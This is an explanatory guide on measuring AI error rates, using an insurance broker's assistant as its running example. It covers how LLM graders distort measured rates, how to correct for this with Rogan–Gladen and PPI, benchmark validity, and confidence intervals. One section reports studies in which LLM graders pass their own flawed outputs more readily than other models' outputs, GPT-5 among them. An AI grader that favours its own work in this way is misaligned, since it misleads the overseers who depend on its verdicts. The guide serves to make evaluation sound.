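| Evidence and time | The letter and the policy document, no web search, about two minutes per explanation |
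| Blinding | Annotators did not see the model's name, whether the validator was on, any automatic verdict or each other's labels |
| Agreement before discussion | Both flagged 10, only one flagged 20, neither flagged 970; kappa 0.49, positive agreement 50% |
| Adjudication | A third handler reviewed the 20 disputed explanations and upheld 8 flags, giving 18 errors, or 1.8% |
| Hidden checks | The annotators found 28 and 29 of 40 planted errors, which are not part of the 1,000 |
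| Exclusions | No annotators or explanations removed |
| Individual labels | Available for every explanation, as they stood before adjudication |

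## How do errors by automatic graders change a measured rate?

Human labeling is slow and expensive, so tests that cover thousands of outputs often use a language model as the grader. The tester gives it a definition of the error, the user's request, the output and any source document. The grader answers yes or no, gives a score, or picks the better of two outputs, and a program counts the verdicts. Some verdicts are wrong, and testing more outputs doesn't make the mistakes cancel out.

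### From the true rate to the measured rate

Every flag is either a real error that the grader caught or a false alarm. The share of outputs that a grader flags therefore depends on its true positive rate (TPR), its false positive rate (FPR) and the true error rate:

```
measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)
```

Suppose 2% of the assistant's explanations contain a claim that the insurer's letter doesn't support. The broker's grader has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.03. Out of 10,000 explanations, 200 contain an error, and the grader flags 180 of them. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 explanations without an error. The measured rate is therefore 474 in 10,000, or 4.7%, and 38% of the flags are correct. With this TPR and FPR, the grader overstates any true rate below about 23% and understates any above it.

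Now suppose the broker adds a validator that rewrites chatty explanations in formal language but leaves every claim unchanged. The true rate is still 2%. But the grader wrongly flags formal explanations less often, so its FPR falls to 0.01. The measured rate drops to 0.90 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%, or 2.8%. That is about 41% lower than before, even though customers receive just as many unsupported claims.

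A grader that is equally accurate on two systems can still give them different rates when their true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each produce harmful output on half of the requests. The grader grades 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet it gives one a rate of 0.60 and the other 0.46. These figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. Most of the grader's mistakes are false alarms on the first system and misses on the second.

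The same doubt applies to the comparison of GPT-5 with older models, because OpenAI reported how often its grader agreed with people overall, but not the grader's TPR and FPR for each model. Suppose that 8% of the claims from both GPT-4o and gpt-5-main were wrong and the grader caught 80% of the wrong claims. An FPR of 7.1% for GPT-4o and 3.5% for gpt-5-main would then produce the published error rates of 12.9% and 9.6%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the overall agreement figure can't rule it out.

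### Why a grader may treat two systems differently

Graders tend to favour their own model's outputs. A grader may also score these outputs highly because they really are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the grader's scores with trusted reference judgements. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how different graders ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them.

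On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight models showed some preference for their own answers. This preference was slightly weaker when the graders knew which model had written each answer, so hiding the names did not help. The other models' rankings are not reference labels, so the study shows a preference relative to other graders but not which graders ranked the answers correctly.

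Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often a grader passed an output that had failed the check. On the coding tasks, most of the 12 graders wrongly passed their own outputs significantly more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own, although it was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct. For instructions such as "no commas", only two graders showed a statistically significant preference for their own outputs. A majority vote among five graders from different model families reduced the bias on these instructions but didn't remove it.

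Graders may also reward length. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) constructs an example in which such a bias hides a real improvement. New instructions make an assistant's feedback plainer and shorter and raise its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but a grader that favors long answers scores the new feedback 0.08 points lower than the old. This grader agrees well with human labels overall, so it would have passed a routine check.

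Some grading errors mostly affect one model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) checks safety classifiers for such problems by measuring their misses and false alarms separately for each style of output.

### Changing the instructions or the grader

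The wording of a grader's instructions can change its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran a small test of two graders on ten questions, using two wordings of the same instructions. In 5 of the 20 grader-question pairs, the response that the grader preferred in most of its 20 trials changed with the wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) ran a larger test with 25 graders and 880 items, and accounted for graders sometimes disagreeing with themselves even when the instructions are identical. Rewording lowered agreement further on all four tasks, and by a practically meaningful amount on two.

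*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that a new prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point but left the grader's agreement with people largely stable. Both can happen because individual scores can change in both directions without making the grader less accurate overall. But stable agreement doesn't guarantee a stable error rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues' two systems show.

Replacing the grader with a newer version is riskier because it can shift the scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 2,377 student essays. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched graders between two years could mistake such a shift for a change in its students' writing.

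Testers can't assume that a newer grader is simply stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this assumption on three model updates, using machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one, while the direction of Gemma's change was uncertain. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. A tester can adjust for a grader that has become uniformly more lenient, but can't recover the differences between proposals that all received the same score.

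*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regrading a fixed set of human-labelled outputs at intervals. The outputs and labels stay the same, so any lasting change in the verdicts must come from the grader. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading only 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Detecting a change in the rate of rare yes-or-no errors takes a much larger set. For instance, if the broker's FPR fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the expected number of false alarms on 20 sound explanations would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, a change too small to notice.

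### Working back to the true rate

If the tester knows the grader's TPR and FPR, the formula for the measured rate can be solved for the true rate:

```
true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)
```

For the broker's original explanations, this gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 2%. For the formal ones, it gives (0.0278 − 0.01) / 0.89, also 2%, so the apparent improvement disappears. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that act as graders.

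The correction works only if the TPR and FPR apply to the outputs being graded. Suppose the broker measured the FPR before adding the validator and reuses 0.03 for the formal explanations. The corrected rate is (0.0278 − 0.03) / 0.87, or about −0.25%. An error rate can't be negative, so the usual practice is to report zero. The broker would conclude that the validator had eliminated every unsupported claim, which is even further from the true rate than the uncorrected 2.78%.

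The correction also becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close, because dividing by the small difference between them magnifies any error in the other figures. If they are equal, the grader flags acceptable and faulty outputs equally often, so its flags contain no information about the true rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports both problems in one comparison. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The gap between the grader's true positive rate and false positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of grader error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed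 this false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Even on maths questions, where the grader seemed to treat the two models similarly, using the same grader error rates for both produced a significant difference of 8.9 points between models that were almost exactly tied. A tester therefore needs strong evidence that the rates are the same before sharing them between systems.

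### Including the grader's uncertainty

The TPR and FPR are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the result. If M is the measured rate over n outputs, R is the corrected rate, and the human-labelled sample has m₀ sound outputs and m₁ faulty ones, the variance of R is approximately:

```
 M(1 − M)/n + (1 − R)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + R² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁
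 ---------------------------------------------------------------
                        (TPR − FPR)²
```

The first term on the top line comes from the limited number of graded outputs, and the other two come from the limited number of human labels. Multiplying the square root of the variance by 1.96 gives an approximate 95% margin of error.

Suppose the broker's staff label a random 600 of the 10,000 original explanations and find 588 sound and 12 faulty. The measured rate comes from the grader's verdicts on the other 9,400. The corrected rate is 2% with a margin of about 1.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.7%. If the broker treated the TPR and FPR as exactly known, the margin would appear to be only 0.5 points. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the FPR, because nearly all the explanations are sound.

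The broker could also use only the 600 human labels, which give an estimate of 2% with a margin of about 1.1 points. This is better than the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues show that human labels alone often do better when errors are rare. If a grader is right 90% of the time on both sound and faulty outputs, their correction beats human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If the grader is right less than about 85% of the time on both, the correction never does. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though a grader was on an easier benchmark.

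### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the tester subtracts the human rate from the grader's rate on the human-labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the remaining explanations. Suppose the grader flags 28 of the 600 human-labelled explanations (4.7%) and people find errors in 12 (2.0%). The grader's rate is 2.7 points too high on this sample. If the grader also flags 4.7% of the other 9,400, the PPI estimate is 4.7% − 2.7% = 2.0%.

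A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and lets the grader adjust it:

```
estimate = human rate on the labelled sample
           + λ × (grader's rate on the rest − grader's rate on the labelled sample)
```

The weight λ depends on how informative the grader is. At λ = 0 the method uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The best weight in the broker's example is about 0.36. If the labelled sample contained unusually few errors by chance, the grader would probably flag fewer explanations there than elsewhere, and the formula would raise the estimate.

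The table compares the methods on the broker's 10,000 explanations. The margins are approximate, and an exact interval would be lopsided because the sample contains so few errors.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw rate | 4.7% | 0.4 |
| 600 human labels alone | 2.0% | 1.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.0% | 1.7 |
| PPI | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| PPI++ | 2.0% | 0.9 |

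The raw rate has the smallest margin and is the only one that is wrong. PPI++ is the only method that improves on the human labels, and the improvement is modest. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative:

```
effective labels = labelled / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labelled / total))
```

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. For the broker, ρ² is about 0.33, so the effective number of human labels is about 870. The ten thousand automatic grades are worth roughly 270 extra human labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 not worth using.

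Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the grader is perfect. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless.

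Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when errors are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, as long as the grader's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) stay the same. PPI can be biased in that situation, which matters if the labels come from an old batch or a collection of difficult cases. A tester who labels a random sample of the outputs under test doesn't have that problem, so PPI++ is usually the better choice for comparing systems.

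The correction is needed even when a grader agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a grader of yes-or-no outcomes had a kappa of 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement. Tests on its raw verdicts still found a difference between identical groups about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. He found the same problem in real data, where six graders' average scores on 860 student essays differed highly significantly between four essay topics, though trained human raters had found no such difference. PPI with 30 labelled essays per topic removed the false finding.

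### Checking the grader on each system

The procedure below draws mainly on advice from Arawjo, Fiedler, and Chouldechova and colleagues. In the broker's case, the two systems are the assistant with and without the validator.

1. Choose a grader from a different model family from the systems, and fix its version, instructions and settings. Do any tuning on outputs that won't be in the test.
2. Run both systems on the same requests and grade every output, without telling the grader which system produced it.
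3. Pick a random set of requests and have people label both systems' outputs for them. The labellers shouldn't know the system or the grader's verdict.
4. Calculate the TPR and FPR separately for each system, with confidence intervals. Overall agreement isn't enough.
5. Estimate each system's error rate from its own labels, for example with PPI++, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference that keeps the two outputs for each request together.
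6. If the TPR and FPR are close for either system, rely on the human labels or make a weaker claim.

The broker might get these results:

| | Without the validator | With the validator |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's rate on unlabelled explanations | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Errors people found in 600 explanations | 12 | 12 |
| Of those, flagged by the grader | 11 | 11 |
| Sound explanations wrongly flagged | 18 of 588 (3.1%) | 6 of 588 (1.0%) |
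| PPI++ estimate of the true rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The apparent improvement came from the grader raising fewer false alarms about the formal explanations (fourth row). People found just as many errors in them.

Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per system, but that is far too few for an error this rare, since 30 explanations would contain an average of 0.6 errors. Even 600 labels give only a rough estimate of the true positive rate, because catching 11 errors out of 12 is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 65% to 99%. The broker could narrow that range by adding explanations with planted errors, but these may be easier to spot than the errors the assistant makes by itself.

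## When does a benchmark score say something about real use?

Suppose the insurance broker reads that a model has a hallucination rate of 2% on a benchmark of news summaries. Whether the broker can use that figure to judge how often the model will hallucinate in the broker's own letters depends on three kinds of validity.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. Content validity is the degree to which its requests cover all the important parts of that property. A test of letter-reading that contained only one-page letters would have low content validity. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other requests, users and settings.

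### How often benchmark papers address validity

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. They started with 46,114 papers and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to discard most of the irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522. The experts excluded another 77 and answered a list of questions about each of the other 445.

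| What the benchmark paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the property it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Picks at least some test items at random | 17.1% |
| Reports statistical tests or uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, meaning that other researchers define the same property, such as "harmlessness", differently. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on data that was easy to get, which can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of maths questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles awkward ones.

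These percentages are rough. Two experts separately reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52. The review also covers what papers reported, not whether their scores predicted performance in real use. A benchmark with a vague definition might still predict it quite well. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, which include many of the tests that buyers see.

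Testers can also check validity by comparing benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several tests of one property should give similar results and agree less with tests of other properties. A closed-book quiz and a test of summaries may both produce a "hallucination rate". If they rank models very differently, they are probably measuring different things, and a buyer shouldn't treat the two rates as interchangeable. Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence, since they can share a flaw.

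### Who writes the questions

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, describe a test that went wrong because an expert joined too late. They prepared 64 questions on voting rules and medical diagnosis. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions, but the researchers wrote the medical ones themselves from public sources and only then asked a physician to answer them. The older model GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all 64, and an automatic grader scored every answer on 12 measures, including a total hallucination score.

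On voting rules, the model scored worse than the expert, with a total of 11.0 against 9.2 (higher is worse). On medicine, the physician scored considerably worse than the model. The grader found no references to sources in the physician's answers, and when the researchers asked what he would cite if he had to, he said "med school". The model often mentioned sources. The grader also found about three times as many factual claims in the physician's answers as in the model's.

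Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must take part from the start. This is sensible, but the study had one expert per field and can't separate the effect of timing from other differences. For example, questions about voting rules have a single correct legal answer, whereas a diagnosis often stays open until the test results arrive. The definition of hallucination was also part of the problem, because it included any unhedged statement without an adequate source, which would cover much of what most doctors tell patients. Four of the 12 measures were zero for every answer in both fields, apparently because they detect signs of fiction.

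The study suggests a simple check. The broker could ask an experienced claims handler to write 50 explanations, confirm that they are right, and mix them in with the assistant's. If the grader flags many of the handler's explanations, the grader or the definition needs to be improved.

### Answers hidden in the input

A benchmark may contain a shortcut, a clue that lets a system score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for shortcuts in tests of hallucination detectors. A detector scores how likely each answer is to be a hallucination, often by analysing the model's internal activity while it processes the answer.

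The usual measure of a hallucination detector is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In four of the six datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined, the text given to the model contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. They built a baseline that uses no information about the model and measures only how similar the wording of the two answers is. On HaluEval, a widely used dataset of questions and answers, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98, and their own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96. When they ran DRIFT again on answers the model had written freely, its score fell to 0.62.

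They then tried 22 detection methods on all the datasets that suited them. On RAGTruth, where people labelled answers that models had written from documents in the normal way, nearly every method scored between 0.39 and 0.57. If the test portion held 100 examples, as the paper's description of its data implies, pure guessing would usually land anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62. So most of the methods were indistinguishable from chance, though a weak signal could have gone unnoticed. (One method scored 0.78 in the table of results, which contradicts the paper's statement that all of them fell between 0.43 and 0.57.)

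The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is good evidence that the shortcut inflated DRIFT's score. It is less clear that shortcuts explain the field's apparent progress in general. Sixteen of the 22 methods scored below 0.70 on HaluEval even with the answers in the input, so their scores had little room to fall. The team had to rebuild some of those methods, which may have weakened them.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu single out two detectors, DRIFT and the older SAPLMA, as consistently better than chance. Both were trained on labelled examples, and both scored 0.91 on the HaluBench dataset. The paper describes HaluBench as free of the shortcut, but the wording baseline still scored 0.77 on it. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists HaluBench among the many benchmarks whose wrong answers were written by a language model instructed to produce them. A detector may partly learn to recognise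 these deliberate errors, which could read differently from the mistakes a model makes when asked for a correct answer.

Someone choosing a validator should test it on errors their own system has made. It also helps to run a very crude program on the same test, such as one that uses only answer length or shared words. If the crude program does nearly as well as the validator, the test probably contains a shortcut.

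### Long documents and noisy labels

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, listed properties that a good detection benchmark should have and found that no existing benchmark had them all. The largest gaps were the lack of long source documents, which are tiring for people to label, and the lack of realistic mistakes in the labels. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, has carefully checked human labels and three extra sets of labels with deliberate mistakes. These mistakes depend on the example, because real annotators make more mistakes on hard cases.

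Current detectors fell well short of the best possible performance, and label noise made them worse. Asking a language model to judge each answer was competitive with more elaborate methods.

Errors in the test labels alone can make a perfect detector look mediocre. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, the detector flags exactly those 50, and 2% of the labels are wrong at random. One hallucination is then labeled "correct", and 19 correct answers are labeled "hallucination". The detector appears to catch only 49 of 68 hallucinations, or 72%. Most of this drop comes from the mislabeled correct answers, because there are far more correct answers than hallucinations.

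### A detection score is not a hallucination rate

A vendor may report that its detector has "91% accuracy on hallucinations". That figure describes how well the detector separates bad answers from good ones. It doesn't measure how often any model hallucinates, because the people who build a detection dataset choose how many hallucinations to include. In the HaluBench sample that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, half of the 500 answers were hallucinations. A detector's expected AUROC would have been the same with only 50 hallucinations.

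Comparing detection scores between models can also mislead. If a detector scores 0.90 on one model's answers and 0.70 on another's, the first model's errors are easier to spot, but it may make errors more often or less often than the second.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for many kinds of detector, also reports the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of hallucinations. This is closer to what a user of a validator needs, because it is the share of correct answers the validator would block while catching nearly all the hallucinations. This rate, too, depends on the labels, which *OpenHalDet* assigns by comparing answers with references and describes as scalable labels, not as factual judgements certified by people.

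### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The model can then score well because it has memorized the test. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the GSM8K problems were in their training data.

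AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test of factual recall, has both public and private questions, so a similar check is possible. For the 86 models tested when version 1.1 came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the two sets. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions, on a scale from −100 to 100. If many models had memorised the public questions, they should have scored noticeably higher on them than on the private ones.

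The check is reassuring about widespread memorising, but it can't rule out several other problems:

- **A few contaminated models.** If one model gained 15 points from memorised questions and the other 85 gained nothing, the average would move by less than 0.2 points.
- **Unequal difficulty.** If the public questions happened to be slightly harder, that could hide a small gain from memorising them.
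- **Leaks of the private questions.** Testing a commercial model means sending the questions to a company's servers, so their secrecy depends partly on that company.
- **A shared origin.** If both sets came from the automated question writer that Jackson and colleagues used for the first version, a developer who trained a model on similar machine-written questions could raise both scores together.

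The check also has no bearing on external validity. Both sets are closed-book, whereas the broker's assistant always has a letter to read.

People can tune a system to a benchmark's score even when the questions are private. Norman and colleagues recall a 2015 image-recognition contest where one team announced a large improvement after submitting 200 versions of its system, more than all the other entrants combined. If every version were equally good and the scores had random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 200 scores would still be about 2.7 points above the true level.

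Questions can also become saturated, which means that nearly every model answers them correctly and they no longer help to tell models apart. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions for the 3,000-question version 1.1 of the benchmark, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Scores from different versions of a benchmark therefore can't show whether models are improving.

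### When the report leaves out the details

Readers can judge validity only if the tester describes the test. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticized GPT-6 Astra's system card for giving "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of test items.

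The hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post changed within hours, from 4.2% in early versions to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Interpreting that change requires knowing the number of test items. A rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points with 200 items and 0.4 points with 10,000. A drop to 2% could easily be noise with 200 items, but with 10,000 it would suggest that something about the model or the test had changed.

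OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. It said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate. This explains why the figures might change, but it doesn't address the missing item count. The card's change log, which runs to September 29, lists corrections to other tests, including a misconfigured medical one, but none to the hallucination section, which still gives no item count.

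According to a disclaimer in the launch post, the scores are also the highest the model got at any level of reasoning effort, so a buyer who runs it at a lower setting may well get worse results. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are common and that companies should state what they changed about the test.

### Building a test set from real traffic

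It is hard to tell from a published benchmark whether its scores predict real use. OpenAI recommends one of its medical tests, HealthBench Professional, partly because gains on it have predicted gains on other tests that the company holds back. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the gains carry over to real use. Tests can be much worse at predicting real use than at predicting other test scores. In Williams and colleagues' study, OpenAI's difficult prompts did about as well as chance at predicting large rises and falls in disallowed content after release. A company with its own records can avoid much of this problem by testing on them.

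The broker starts by listing every letter that reached the assistant over, say, the last three months. The list should include letters that caused a crash or that staff gave up on and processed by hand, because leaving them out would remove many of the hardest cases. The letters should stay as they arrived, with the creases and bad photographs. Names and claim numbers may have to change for privacy, but the replacements should follow the same pattern, because blacking out a claim number changes the task.

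The broker should then pick letters at random. If an important kind is rare, it makes sense to pick extra letters of that kind and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a tenth of the letters are photographs:

| Letters | Share of all letters | Number tested | Wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 90% | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| Photographed | 10% | 300 | 33 (11%) |

Pooling the results gives 39 errors in 600, or 6.5%. Weighting each error rate by its share of the letters gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2.9%, which is the better estimate for the broker's actual post.

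Complaints and known failures belong in a separate set. They help show what goes wrong, but adding them to the random sample would inflate the measured error rate, just as OpenAI's user-flagged conversations overstate how often its models make mistakes.

A claims handler should help define the errors before anyone runs the test, and should write down the correct amount for each letter without seeing the assistant's answer. When the broker sets some letters aside for tuning, it should keep all the letters about the same claim in the same set, because they often repeat the same figures. The broker should also record how many times anyone has run the final test, because using it to choose the best of many versions will make the winner look better than it is.

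Insurers change their templates and customers change their phones, so the test set will go out of date. Each quarter, the broker can add a fresh random sample and also rerun the assistant on the old sample. If the error rate rises only on the new letters, the letters have probably become harder. If it rises on the old letters too, the assistant has probably got worse.

The most direct check is to have staff compare a random sample of live records with the original letters after launch. If the error rate was 2.9% in the test but is 6% in the live sample, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the broker should look for what the test set left out.

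## How many test cases does a reliable comparison need?

If the broker checks 100 randomly chosen explanations and finds that two contain an unsupported claim, the measured error rate is 2%. Another 100 might contain none or five, even though the assistant hasn't changed. This chance variation, called sampling error, shrinks slowly as the test grows, so a test large enough to compare common errors may be far too small for rare ones.

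### The margin of error around one rate

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For a rate p measured on n independent cases, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Two errors in 100 cases give a measured error rate of 2%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many cases. The usual 95% confidence interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although an error rate can't be negative. If the broker repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

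The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

```
        p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) )
        --------------------------------------------
                        1 + z²/n
```

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With two errors in 100 test cases, the numerator is 0.0392 ± 0.0335 and the denominator is 1.038, so the interval runs from about 0.6% to 7.0%. The true error rate could plausibly be more than three times the measured 2%.

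### The dispute over small tests

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent cases roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this interval for tests of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that the interval makes small tests look more precise than they are.

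Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models with known accuracy, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. When a model got every question right or every question wrong, the usual interval had zero width, which implies complete certainty. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of possible rates and update it using the results.

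The 92.5% figure is an average over models with accuracies from 0% to 100%, and the usual interval does worse when errors are rare. If the true error rate is 2%, the interval from 100 cases contains it only about 87% of the time, mainly because there is a 13% chance of finding no errors. With 1,000 cases, the interval contains the true rate close to 95% of the time.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both recommend reporting test scores with a margin of error. Miller assumes many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of them. They don't name an exact cutoff because it depends on the test. For a single error rate, the Wilson interval is the better default because it is as easy to compute as the normal approximation and gives nearly the same answer on large tests.

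### When a test finds no errors

Suppose the broker checks 300 explanations and finds no threats against policyholders. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore can't comfortably rule out a rate near 1%.

By the rule of three, if n independent cases contain no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the broker's grader catches only half of all threats, 300 explanations without a flag are consistent with a true rate as high as about 2%.

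To support a claim that fewer than one explanation in 1,000 contains a threat, the broker would need about 3,000 cases without a single threat, and a grader that rarely misses one.

### A thousand claims from 100 answers

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Factual claims from the same answer usually aren't, because one misunderstanding can make several of them wrong. The same applies to several questions about one document, or several letters about one insurance claim. Statisticians call such groups clusters.

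Suppose the broker checks 100 answers with ten claims each and finds 50 wrong claims, or 5%. The standard error then depends on how the wrong claims are distributed. Miller's formula for clustered data simplifies here to

```
standard error = (1 / number of claims) × √( sum over answers of (wrong claims − expected wrong claims)² )
```

The expected number is 0.5 per answer, which is 5% of ten claims.

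| Distribution of the 50 wrong claims | 95% margin, in percentage points | Equivalent number of independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | about 1.4 | 1,000 |
| Five in each of 10 answers | 2.9 | about 210 |
| Ten in each of 5 answers | 4.3 | 100 |

In the last row, every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so once the broker has checked one claim in an answer, checking the other nine adds no information.

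Miller found that the effect of clustering on the standard error varies widely between real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for clusters made its standard error about three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. For RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%. A tester therefore has to calculate the effect from the results of each test.

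Even this correction can fail when there are few clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. The broker can avoid the problem by measuring the share of answers with at least one wrong claim, if that is also the rate customers care about.

### Running the same requests again

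A model can answer the same request differently each time, so some of the variation in a test comes from the model and some from the choice of requests. Miller separates the two. If each of n requests is run K times, then

```
variance of the average = (variance between requests + variance within requests / K) / n
```

Repeating a test on the same cases reduces only the uncertainty from random variation between runs. Suppose that in a test of 100 letters, two always cause an error and the others never do. Ten runs will each give exactly 2%, but a different 100 letters might give 0% or 5%. At the other extreme, if every letter has a 2% chance of causing an error on each run, ten runs of 100 letters are as informative as one run of 1,000 letters.

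Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes published results whose error bars cover only the variation between runs. But Wang also found that when two models answer the same questions, the variation within questions is usually the larger part, so averaging several runs can help a lot. HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, can typically detect a difference between two models only if it is at least 11 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question or averaging over runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang studied only tests of correctness, so these findings may not hold for harmful output.

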